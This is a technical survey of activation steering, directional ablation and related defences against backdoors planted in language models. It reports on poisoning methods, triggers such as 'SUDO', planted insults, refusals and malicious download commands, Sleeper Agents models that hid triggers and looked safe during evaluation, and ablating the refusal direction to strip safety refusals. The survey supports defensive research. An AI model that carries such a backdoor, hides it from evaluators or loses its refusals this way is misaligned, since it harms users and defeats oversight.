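# Activation steering and directional ablation against backdoors in language models

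## Backdoors and directions in a model's activations

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a date or some other property of the text. The model answers normally without it, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Activation steering and directional ablation are methods of suppressing a backdoor by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. A defender runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, compares the activations, and finds a direction that separates the two groups. The defender then cancels that direction, either each time the model runs or permanently by editing the weights.

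Researchers developed activation steering and directional ablation on other behaviours, notably the refusal of harmful requests. Most of the work applying these methods to backdoors in language models dates from 2025 and 2026. Researchers still disagree about whether cancelling a direction removes a backdoor or only keeps it from showing.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Most experiments plant the backdoor by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses the usual kind of training set, which mixes ordinary prompts and answers with prompts that have the trigger inserted by a fixed rule, each followed by the response the attacker wants. For example, if the trigger is a made-up word and the planted behaviour is abuse, the training set might include a question about boiling eggs with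 a helpful answer, and a question about train times that contains the made-up word and is answered with an insult.

The clean examples matter as much as the poisoned ones. A model trained only on insults would probably insult everybody, and its owner would soon notice. When the training set contains both insulting and helpful examples, only the made-up word reliably distinguishes them, so the model can fit the whole set only if its answers depend on that word.

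Backdoors described in the literature make models use hostile language, refuse chosen requests or write malicious code. Kim and colleagues consider the risk particularly relevant to open-weight models, which people download, adapt and pass on, because whoever downloads one usually has no access to its training data.

The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered prompts on which the model produces the planted behaviour. The ASR depends on how successes are counted. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built models that act as command-line assistants. They drew 32 responses to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one response contained a command to download and run the attacker's script. By that rule, a model that issued the command in 5% of independent attempts would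 score about 81%. The rule suits the threat, since an attacker may need to succeed only once, but the resulting ASR is hard to compare with one based on a single response per prompt.

The experiment by Hu and colleagues also shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the fine-tuning. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or a piece of one), trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on it from scratch, and then trained each model further on clean data. In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing "anthropic". The finished 4-billion-parameter model issued the attacker's command on 92.7% of triggered prompts, by the 32-response rule, and never on a standard set of clean command-line tasks. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rate was 10.5%. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning.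 After the first stage of training, poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% and an unpoisoned one 58.3%.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens, and found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents was enough to backdoor a model of any of these sizes. They saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. As a dataset grows, a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of it, so they are harder to find by inspection.

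Developers commonly train a model in several further stages before releasing it, but this training does not reliably remove backdoors. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which made backdoor removal a research problem of its own. They trained models with deceptive backdoors and then applied standard safety training. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the planted behaviours could persist through supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding the answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (provoking the bad behaviour and training against it). In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in evaluation while the backdoor remained.

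Later measurements suggest that backdoors can partly survive clean fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A further 150 steps of reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the rest, and in one test of the largest model the ASR rose from 6% to 12%, for reasons that remain unclear. A second backdoor, designed to persist, had an ASR of 74% in the 7-billion-parameter model after the fine-tuning and 76% after the reinforcement learning. Clean fine-tuning can therefore remove most of a simple backdoor, but a defender cannot rely on it against one designed to persist.

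In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor was barely visible after the first stage of training because the model had not yet learned the chat format used for testing. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, and the attack success rate of the 4-billion-parameter model was then 92.0%. After each of the next two stages of clean training, the rate was 91.3% and 92.7%, respectively.

Kim and colleagues consider a backdoor successfully removed if the repaired model answers a triggered prompt as the backdoored model answers the same prompt without the trigger, and if the repaired model's answers to clean prompts stay the same. The second condition is easy to neglect, since a defence could reach an attack success rate (ASR) of zero by wrecking the model.

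### The residual stream

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it.

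Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that the earlier layers have added. For one layer and one token:

h(after) = h(before) + W₁z₁ + W₂z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the internal results of the attention part and the MLP, and W₁ and W₂ are the output matrices that convert those results into vectors the same size as h. Researchers say a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies h by a matrix and "writes" to it when it adds a vector.

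The stream does no processing itself, and all the layers pass information to one another through it. If a trigger early in a prompt changes the model's answer, its effect has to pass through these vectors, which makes the stream a natural place to intervene. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

The stream also has no privileged basis. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly the same. There is no particular reason to expect a concept such as "the trigger is present" to occupy a single coordinate of the vector, so researchers look for directions, which may combine thousands of coordinates. The space has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different pieces of information can occupy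 different directions with little interference.

The simplest effect a trigger could have on an activation vector is to shift it a fixed distance in one fixed direction. The architecture does not guarantee this, and much of the dispute over activation-based defences is about how closely real backdoors fit that description.

### Finding a direction and cancelling it

To find a candidate direction, a defender who knows the trigger collects activations at some layer for a set of triggered prompts and a set of clean ones, averages each set, and subtracts:

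v = m(triggered) − m(clean)

This is the difference of means. Averaging is meant to cancel whatever has nothing to do with the trigger. Individual prompts may be about eggs or trains, but if both sets contain the same topics in the same proportions, the topics cancel in the subtraction. If the sets are badly matched, some of the mismatch ends up in v, and the defender will later remove it along with the backdoor. Kim and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of the model's response. In their study of refusal, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) use a single position near where the response begins.

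Activation steering adds a multiple of the vector to the stream while the model runs:

h' = h + a v

A positive value of a pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative value pushes it away, so a defender against a backdoor would set a to about −1. The defender has to find the right strength by trial. Joad and colleagues, who scale their vectors to length 1, settled on a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. The push is the same size whatever the state contains.

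Directional ablation has no strength to tune. It uses the unit vector r, which is v divided by its own length, and removes from each state exactly as much of r as the state contains:

h' = h − r rᵀ h

The product rᵀh is a single number, the projection of h on r, and the formula subtracts that multiple of r from h. The projection of the new state on r is rᵀh − (rᵀr)(rᵀh), which equals zero because rᵀr = 1. This is why r must have length 1. Ablating a second time therefore changes nothing. The result is also the same whether r points from clean to triggered activations or the other way.

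Ablating a component once may not remove it permanently, because a later layer can write it back into the residual stream. Joad and colleagues therefore ablate at every layer, and at several points within each, but they steer at only one layer.

Weight orthogonalisation achieves the same result without any intervention while the model runs. The defender edits each matrix W that writes to the stream:

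W' = W − r rᵀ W

For any internal result z, the layer now contributes W'z = Wz − r(rᵀWz). This is its old contribution with the component along r removed, so the layer can no longer write in that direction.

If the defender edits every such matrix, including the one that produces the initial token vectors, the edited model matches a model with ablation at every layer. In both models, the initial vector has no component along r. Suppose the two streams agree up to some layer and have no component along r. Both models then compute the same z. The ablated model adds Wz to its stream and ablates the sum. Since the stream had no component along r, the ablation only changes Wz to W'z. The edited model adds W'z directly, so the streams still agree and still have no component along r. The same reasoning applies to each later layer. (If the layers also add constant vectors, called biases, the defender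 must edit those too.) Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) prove this equivalence in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

Editing the weights matches full ablation only if the edit uses one direction for the whole model and covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Kim and colleagues estimate a separate direction for each layer and edit only layers 12 to 34. Each edited matrix then writes nothing along its own layer's direction, but anything earlier layers wrote along that direction stays in the stream. Their edit therefore removes less than full ablation, and arguments about full ablation do not automatically apply to it.

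### Refusal as the model for the method

Arditi and colleagues worked on refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In 13 open models of up to 72 billion parameters they took the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions. In each model they found one direction with a striking pair of properties: when they erased it from the residual stream the model stopped refusing harmful instructions, and when they added it the model refused harmless ones. Orthogonalising the weights against the direction produced models that had largely lost the ability to refuse. (They use "attack success rate" for the success of such a jailbreak, so their rates say nothing about backdoors.)

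The procedure used for refusal also works for backdoors, with triggered and clean prompts replacing harmful and harmless ones, and the planted behaviour replacing refusal. It is less obvious that the result will be the same. Safety training teaches refusal across a very wide range of requests, so a general internal signal of harm is useful to a model. But a backdoor may depend on a single string of characters, which a model might handle through several narrow associations that share no common signal.

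Later work has narrowed the claim made by Arditi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024), even for refusal. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) distinguish between adding a direction, which tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and ablating it, which gives evidence on whether the behaviour needs it. They tried subspaces of one, two, three and five directions on two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. One direction accounted for nearly all of the effect in both tests when the refusals came from safety training, but even five did not give reliable control over refusals induced by an instruction, such as a system prompt telling the model to turn down every request.

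Defenders against backdoors care mostly about the ablation test. A direction that triggers the planted behaviour when added may be only one of several ways the model can produce that behaviour, in which case ablating it leaves the others intact.

Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern across 11 sets of prompts, which included unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and incomplete questions. The refusal directions for these sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Yet adding any of them raised refusal in much the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts. Ablating the safety direction, by contrast, affected some kinds of refusal more than others. Refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests it had other reasons to decline.

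Adding a direction to a model's activations can control a backdoor well even when ablating that direction works poorly. Geometry helps explain this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablating one still leaves about 87% of the length of a vector along the other.

### An example in two dimensions

A residual stream with only two dimensions is enough to show how the interventions differ. On a clean prompt, the state is (1, 0). The trigger adds (0.6, 0.8), so the state on a triggered prompt is (1.6, 0.8). The difference v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, so r is the same vector.

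Steering with a = −1 takes the triggered state back to (1, 0), where it would have been without the trigger. On a clean prompt, the same subtraction gives (0.4, −0.8), a state the model did not reach with or without the trigger before steering. To avoid this, a defender could use a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) to detect triggered prompts and steer only on those, but could also just block them.

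Ablation subtracts each state's component along r. The clean state has a projection of 0.6 on r, and subtracting 0.6 r gives (0.64, −0.48). The triggered state has a projection of 1.6, and subtracting 1.6 r gives the same state, so later layers get no information from it about whether the trigger was present. This shared state lies 0.6 away from the original clean state, because ablation also removed the component along r that the clean state had without the trigger.

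Before scaling v to length 1, Kim and colleagues remove the part of it that lies along the average clean state. In the example, this leaves (0, 0.8), which scales to (0, 1). Ablating along (0, 1) keeps the clean state at (1, 0) and moves the triggered state to (1.6, 0).

| Intervention | Clean state becomes | Triggered state becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0.8) |
| Subtract v | (0.4, −0.8) | (1, 0) |
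| Ablate along r = (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Ablate along (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.6, 0) |

Using the adjusted direction leaves the clean state unchanged and part of the trigger's effect in place. That remainder may be harmless, because many transformers rescale the stream to a standard length before each layer reads it, and after rescaling (1.6, 0) and (1, 0) are the same vector. But only the average clean state is protected. A clean prompt with a component along (0, 1) would still lose that component, which may have been useful to the model. Kim and colleagues found this conflict with the directions that control refusal.

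Real models also differ from the example because the trigger pushes some prompts further than others. If the push on one prompt is twice as large, the triggered state is (2.2, 1.6). Subtracting v leaves (1.6, 0.8), which is the state of an ordinary triggered prompt with no defence, so the planted behaviour may well appear. Ablation along r gives (0.64, −0.48) again, because it removes the whole component along r, whatever its size. However, ablation leaves any part of a push at right angles to r unchanged, and a difference of means is an average, so it doesn't show how much the individual pushes vary around it.

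The trigger's effect on the activations also changes with depth. At an early layer, the direction that separates triggered from clean inputs may reflect little more than the presence of an unusual word. At later layers, it may reflect the response the model is about to give, after attention has carried the trigger's influence to later tokens and the MLPs have transformed it. A direction estimated at one layer can therefore be wrong at another. This is a reason to estimate the direction separately at each layer, as Kim and colleagues do, or to search for the layer where the intervention works best.

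## How activation-based defences moved from text classifiers to text generators

Researchers developed most early backdoor defences for classifiers, models that give each input one label from a short list. A backdoored sentiment classifier might label any review containing the string "cf" positive, even a scathing one. The attacker wants one particular label, and every test input has a correct label, so a defender can count how many answers a defence corrects and how many it makes wrong.

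### Clamping abnormal activations

Some defences for classifiers clean up the input text. ONION deletes words that make a sentence unusually improbable, and AttDef deletes words that contribute too much to the prediction. Neither helps much when the trigger is a writing style or sentence structure, because there is no trigger word to delete. In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the defence to the model's activations instead. They had noticed that triggered inputs push some neurons (individual coordinates of a layer's output) well outside their usual range, while others barely change. The defender in their setting knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's target label, but has a small set of clean, labelled examples.

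The method first flags suspicious inputs. It runs the clean examples through the classifier and records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron in every layer. A neuron counts as normal on a new input if its value is within three standard deviations of its mean, a range that covers 99.7% of values if they follow a bell curve. The input's score is the share of neurons that are normal, and the method flags inputs with low scores. Yi and colleagues set the threshold to flag 20% of clean inputs, because they would rather treat some clean inputs unnecessarily than miss triggered ones.

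The method then clamps every neuron of a suspicious input to an interval:

a' = max(min(a, upper), lower)

A value inside the interval stays as it is, and a value outside it moves to the nearer end. Narrow intervals remove more of the trigger's effect, but they also distort clean inputs. The defender chooses the intervals by minimising this sum on the clean examples:

(mean squared change in the class scores) + λ × (width of the intervals)

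A classifier assigns a class score to each possible label, then picks the label with the highest score. The first term keeps the clamped classifier close to the original on clean inputs, the second narrows the intervals, and λ sets the balance between them.

Yi and colleagues tested the method on BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, using film reviews, Yelp reviews, hate speech and news articles. They poisoned 20% of each training set with one of four triggers: rare words such as "cf" and "mn", the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", a particular syntactic template, or a biblical style. With the defence, the classifiers gave triggered inputs the attacker's label 23.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.2% with AttDef and 75.1% with ONION. Their accuracy on clean inputs was 93.1%, about one percentage point below that of classifiers with no backdoor.

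The remaining ASR varies widely by trigger. Averaged across the four datasets, it is about 10% for rare words, 16% for the inserted sentence, 35% for syntax and 36% for style. The backdoor does not cause all of the remaining ASR. Rewriting a text in biblical style changes it so much that a hate-speech classifier with no backdoor labelled only 66% of the rewritten examples correctly.

Clamping treats each coordinate separately, unlike steering and directional ablation. If a trigger shifts many coordinates slightly, each could stay inside its interval and clamping would do nothing. Yi and colleagues tested the defence against backdoors trained to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. The defended classifier's accuracy on triggered film reviews fell from 81% to 75% for the rare-word trigger and from 57% to 44% for the syntactic one. Some neurons' activations still differed between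 triggered and clean inputs, which may be why accuracy fell no further.

### Replacing the modules that carry a backdoor

A year earlier, Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, had tried to find out which parts of a model carry a backdoor. Their models were versions of GPT-2, which generates text, but the planted behaviour was still close to a label: after the trigger, the text turned toxic. (The work appeared at a conference in 2024.)

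Lamparth and Reuel began with toy models of three layers and 338,000 parameters, trained on strings of words with no grammar. Positive words normally followed positive words, but after one positive word, the trigger, the string turned negative. To test a module, they replaced its output with its average over inputs without the trigger (mean ablation). Replacing any one of the MLPs stopped the model from producing negative words after the trigger. Replacing the attention part of a layer usually did not, except in the first layer, where it also wrecked the output.

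They then replaced whole MLPs with something much simpler. They collected the module's activations, found the few directions along which those activations vary most (the principal components a₁, a₂ and so on), and put this function in the module's place:

f(h) = σ₁ (a₁ · h) a₁ + σ₂ (a₂ · h) a₂ + ...

Each term measures how much of h lies along one direction and writes a multiple of that direction back to the residual stream. The scaling factors σ are the only adjustable numbers. Unlike directional ablation, this replacement keeps only one or two directions and discards everything else the MLP did.

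In one toy model, a replacement with a single direction reproduced the backdoor. The share of negative words among the ten most likely next words after the trigger was 0.35, the same as in the unedited model. Reducing the scaling factor to 60% of its fitted value brought that share to zero and left the model's responses to other kinds of input almost unchanged. This is early evidence that a single direction can carry a backdoor, though in a model with a vocabulary of only a few hundred words. The replacement also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its loss on held-out text from 5.46 to 6.25, compared with 7.97 for an untrained model.

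The larger model, GPT-2 Medium, has 355 million parameters and 24 layers. Lamparth and Reuel fine-tuned it on book passages, 3% of which contained a three-word phrase such as "albert and james" followed later by a toxic sentence. They measured the ASR as the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigned to the outputs, not as the percentage of attacks that succeeded. By this measure the backdoor was weak, with outputs averaging 0.29 on triggered prompts and 0.03 on clean ones.

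| Change to the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 | ASR | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 3.25 |
| Average output | 0.12 | 3.34 |
| Two directions, scaled to restore the backdoor | 0.19 | 3.35 |
| Two directions, scaled to weaken it | 0.07 | 3.34 |

The two-direction replacement restored less than half of what mean ablation had removed. When Lamparth and Reuel put similar replacements into a clean GPT-2 Medium, the ASR reached only 0.03, or 0.06 when they also changed the vectors for the trigger words. The directions they found evidently influence the backdoor but do not account for all of it.

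Their last experiment suggests that the backdoor's location is less fixed than the first results implied. They repeated the poisoned fine-tuning with one MLP frozen. Freezing the MLP in layer 2 cut the ASR to 0.14, but freezing the one in layer 13, 16 or 22 worked just as well, even though ablating modules that deep had not significantly affected the original backdoor. A backdoor's location seems to depend partly on which weights training can change, so a defender who picks a location because an earlier study found a backdoor there could easily edit the wrong one.

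### What open-ended generation changes

The interval search in *BadActs* depends on a short list of labels, because it checks that clamping leaves each label's score roughly unchanged. A text generator has no such list, since it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and many different answers to a prompt may be equally good. *ConfGuard* attributes the failure of classifier defences on language models to this large output space and to the fact that each new token depends on the ones before it.

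The harm can also appear late. A backdoored coding assistant might write forty useful lines and then one that downloads the attacker's script. A classifier's defender can examine the activations behind a single decision, but a generator's defender has to choose which tokens to measure and when to intervene. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, look at the attention that generated tokens pay to the prompt, because the trigger is in the prompt and the planted behaviour is in the answer. (Attention had already proved informative in classifiers such as BERT, where trigger tokens can hijack it, as Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, describes.)

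Jin and colleagues compared the attention heads in three backdoored versions of Llama-2 and found that more heads attended to the prompt in nearly identical patterns when it contained a trigger. The 99th percentile of the cosine similarity between heads rose from 0.89–0.93 on clean prompts to 0.97–0.995 on triggered ones. Their defence trains the suspect heads to behave more like the others, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples.

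Once a generator has written the first words of an insult, those words become part of its input and make the rest more likely. A defence may therefore matter most at the start of an answer. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024) applies this idea to conversations in which the trigger is spread over several turns. At each token, its method contrasts the model's final predictions with predictions read from one of the model's intermediate layers, and adjusts the choice of token. This suppressed backdoors but also made clean answers worse, so the method shrinks the correction exponentially as the answer grows, since harmless opening words should make a harmless continuation more likely. The method needs no second model, but it must be applied again for every answer.

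Planted refusals are harder to suppress safely than planted insults. A defender can suppress insults without losing anything of value, but a model should refuse some requests, and a planted refusal may use almost the same words as a legitimate one. Their activations are also similar. Kim and colleagues found that responses to triggered prompts aligned as strongly with the directions that control refusal as responses to harmful prompts did. A defence could therefore reach a low ASR just by making the model refuse less, including when it should refuse.

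### Training for consistency between layers

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model to reduce abrupt changes in its activation vector between layers, without searching for the trigger or for a direction. In a clean model, each layer changes the vector only a little, so the vectors before and after a layer point in similar directions. In backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B, triggered prompts caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers.

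For layer l, the inconsistency is the average over tokens of

1 − cos(h(l), h(l−1))

which is zero when the vectors before and after the layer point the same way. CROW averages this over the layers to get a consistency loss. Since the defender has no triggered prompts, the method imitates the trigger's effect on clean ones:

1. It runs a clean example through the model and calculates how a small change to each coordinate of the initial token vectors would affect the consistency loss.
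2. It moves every coordinate by a fixed amount, usually 0.1, in whichever direction increases the loss.
3. It runs the disturbed example through the model and measures the consistency loss again.
4. It updates the weights to reduce the ordinary language-modelling loss plus α times the consistency loss from step 3.

The language-modelling loss is essential because a model whose layers did nothing would be perfectly consistent but useless. Raising α suppresses the backdoor more strongly but makes the model worse at other tasks.

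Min and colleagues give a theoretical reason for expecting this to help. If each layer enlarges a small disturbance by 10%, 32 layers enlarge it about 21 times, whereas layers that preserve distances leave it as it was. They argue that consistency training makes layers preserve distances. That does not quite follow, since a layer can change every vector only slightly and still treat two neighbouring vectors differently. If a layer f moves any vector by at most τ, the triangle inequality gives

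‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖ + 2τ

The gap between a triggered run and a clean run can then grow by at most 2τ at each layer. This limits the trigger's effect only if the layers also process the triggered prompt smoothly. Training on perturbed clean prompts makes that more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the evidence for CROW is mainly experimental.

CROW needs 100 clean examples but no clean copy of the model. Its fine-tuning took less than four minutes on one A100 graphics processor for every model tested, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The table gives the ASR for BadNets (a fixed-trigger attack) before any defence, after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, and after CROW.

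| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, negative sentiment | 65.0% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 94.5% | 98.5% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-13B, negative sentiment | 74.5% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 91.5% | 85.3% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B, negative sentiment | 92.3% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 92.1% | 92.3% | 2.5% |
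| CodeLlama-7B, code injection | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, code injection | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% |

The planted refusal in Llama-2-7B was the hardest of these to remove. Min and colleagues got its ASR below 3% by raising α by 1, but a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would not know to make that change. With a trigger made of several parts, the ASR for refusal in Llama-2-13B was still 25% after CROW. Some of the other backdoors were easy to remove. In Llama-2-7B, a sentiment backdoor modelled on *Sleeper Agents* worked on only 5% of triggered prompts before any defence, and clean fine-tuning removed it as completely as CROW did.

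CROW had mixed effects on the quality of ordinary answers, as measured by MT-Bench, a set of questions on which another language model marks the answers out of 10. Llama-2-7B with the BadNets sentiment backdoor scored 2.7, apparently because the backdoor had damaged its ordinary answers. CROW raised the score to 3.8, while clean fine-tuning raised it to 5.4. In Mistral-7B with planted refusals, where the damage was smaller, the average score fell from 5.2 to 4.5 after CROW. Kim and colleagues later used CROW as a baseline on newer models and found its results much less consistent.

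### Separating and steering features

Whereas CROW changes how the model treats activations in general, *RepGuard* (NeurIPS 2025) aims to separate abnormal features from those that carry useful meaning. Its premise is that a backdoored model has come to rely on unreliable features, and that defences which leave this reliance in place are superficial. The method locates the suspect features from two perspectives and then decouples them from the rest, without requiring the defender to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. Deciding which features are abnormal is difficult because a rare but legitimate topic may also produce unusual activations, and a planted refusal may depend on features that the model needs for ordinary refusals.

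Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) return to steering with Contrastive-Selective Activation Decomposition and Steering (CS-ADS). CS-ADS contrasts a relatively benign setting with a relatively poisoned one, rather than clean prompts with triggered ones. It decomposes the activations to obtain steering vectors and applies them during generation.

Simple algebra shows why a relative contrast might be enough. Suppose the backdoor adds a fixed vector d to the activations, and that on average it is present at strength p in one setting and q in the other. If the settings otherwise match, the difference between their means is

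(p + c)d − (q + c)d = (p − q)d

where c is any further backdoor activity common to both. The result still points along d, even if neither setting is clean. But a small difference between p and q gives a short vector, which random variation between prompts can easily swamp, and the calculation fails if the backdoor does not act as a fixed shift. Decomposing the activations could help to isolate the part that matters.

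Zhong and colleagues designed CS-ADS to work without auxiliary models or safety datasets, and report that it can defend better than steering vectors computed from such datasets. Kim and colleagues, however, group it with defences that use a clean reference model. Zhong and colleagues' description is more direct evidence because the method is their own, and the difference matters in practice. CleanGen, for example, uses a reference model to replace suspicious tokens during generation, so a defender has to find a second model that does not share the backdoor and run it alongside the first. According to Zhong and colleagues, CS-ADS avoids that requirement, but it still adds computation whenever the model generates text, whereas a defender runs CROW's fine-tuning only once.

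## The view that a backdoor depends on one direction

If a trigger acts by shifting the residual stream along one direction, a defender who knows that direction should be able to stop the planted behaviour by subtracting the direction on a triggered prompt, and to produce the behaviour by adding the direction on a clean prompt. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Backdoor Attribution* and reported some of the strongest evidence for this view.

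They used two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and planted three kinds of backdoor in each:

- **Label modification.** The model sorts news articles into four categories. When lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request, it labels sports articles "World".
- **Fixed output.** The phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of an instruction makes the model reply with a set refusal, "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."
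- **Jailbreak.** The word "SUDO", inserted at a random position in a harmful request, makes the model comply instead of refusing.

Each backdoor came from fine-tuning on 1,000 examples with a poisoning rate of 10%. Yu and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix W as it is and trains a small addition to it:

W' = W + BA

They set the rank to 16, so B has 16 columns, and the addition is always a combination of those columns. Training restricted in this way may be more likely to produce a backdoor that depends on a few directions, so the results may not carry over to backdoors planted in other ways, such as through the poisoned pretraining data of Hu and colleagues.

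### Looking for a signal

Yu and colleagues first checked whether the trigger could be detected from the model's activations. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and trained probes for each layer to tell triggered prompts from clean ones. From layer 1 onwards, the probes classified 90% to 100% of held-out examples correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

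This is weaker evidence for a single direction than it may seem, because both types of probe can separate two groups of states that no single direction separates. One type was a small neural network with 100 hidden units, and the other was a support vector machine with a curved boundary. A model without a backdoor might also carry some trace of Shakespearean verse or a stray "SUDO" to the end of the prompt. Telling that trace apart from the backdoor would require training the same probes on a clean model. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

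Yu and colleagues also tested each probe on layers it was not trained on. Probes trained at layer 3 or later were nearly 100% accurate on neighbouring layers, and those trained after layer 17 worked well on all the remaining layers. The signal therefore seems to change gradually and then settle, so a defender could probably reuse a direction in a nearby layer.

### From attention heads to a vector

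The second step was to find which parts of the model carry the signal. The attention part of a layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. This makes it possible to replace one head's output and leave the rest alone.

Yu and colleagues averaged each head's output at the last token over 96 triggered prompts. They then ran the model on clean prompts, put that average in place of one head's normal output, and measured how much more probable the planted response became. For a clean prompt x and a planted response y of n tokens, the head's score is

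P(y | x, head replaced)^(1/n) − P(y | x)^(1/n)

The exponent 1/n turns the probability of the whole response into an average probability per token (a geometric mean), so long responses don't score near zero just because of their length. Averaging over the clean prompts gives one score per head. The calculation needs only one pass through the model for each prompt, because the response is already known and the model doesn't have to generate it token by token.

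Most heads scored close to zero. The most striking exception was in Llama with the fixed-output backdoor, where one head in layer 30 raised the probability per token by about 20%. A high score means that a head contributes to the backdoor, but even this head could not produce the planted refusal alone. If the probability per token rose from almost nothing to 0.2, a ten-token sentence would have a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

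The last step was to build the backdoor vector by adding up the average triggered outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total. This is not a difference of means. A head's average output on triggered prompts consists of its average output on clean prompts plus whatever the trigger changes, so the sum over the 32 heads is

v = c + d

where c is what the heads normally write and d is the effect of the trigger on them. Subtracting v removes both. If the model needs c to work properly, subtracting v could suppress a backdoor simply by disrupting the model. The comparison with random vectors is important for this reason, because the sum of any 32 heads' outputs also includes their normal contribution.

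### Subtracting and adding the vector

Yu and colleagues changed the residual stream only at the last token in a single layer. They measured the ASR on 256 triggered prompts. For the controls, they drew ten random groups of 32 heads, built a vector from each group in the same way, and averaged the results. Before any change, the ASR on clean prompts was zero for every backdoor.

| Model and backdoor | Clean, vector added | Clean, random vector added | Triggered, no change | Triggered, vector subtracted | Triggered, random vector subtracted |
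|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label modification | 48.39% | 1.94% | 100% | 1.61% | 92.29% |
| Llama, fixed output | 66.02% | 1.25% | 100% | 4.69% | 89.84% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 85.16% | 6.71% | 75.78% | 0.39% | 71.41% |
| Qwen, label modification | 100% | 0.65% | 91.94% | 0% | 89.68% |
| Qwen, fixed output | 48.05% | 3.59% | 100% | 25.00% | 93.36% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 26.56% | 0.63% | 78.91% | 55.86% | 73.13% |

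Subtracting the vector nearly eliminated the three backdoors in Llama. An ASR of 0.39% is one prompt in 256. The rates for label modification seem to be based on only 62 prompts, since they are all multiples of 1/62. Only sports articles can count for that backdoor, and with four categories, they would make up about a quarter of the 256 prompts. If so, 1.61% is one article.

Random vectors lowered the ASR on triggered prompts by only 2 to 10 percentage points, which rules out the idea that any disturbance of this kind would be enough. These controls use the same number of heads as the backdoor vector but may differ from it in length. Heads that respond strongly to the trigger may also write longer vectors, so some of the difference in effect could be due to the vector's length rather than its direction.

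Yu and colleagues counted a fixed-output attack as successful only if the response contained the exact planted sentence. A reworded refusal or gibberish would therefore count in the defence's favour, and an independent reproduction later found many reworded refusals. Adding the vector gives better evidence under this measure. It made Llama write that exact sentence on 66% of clean prompts, which a random disturbance would be very unlikely to do.

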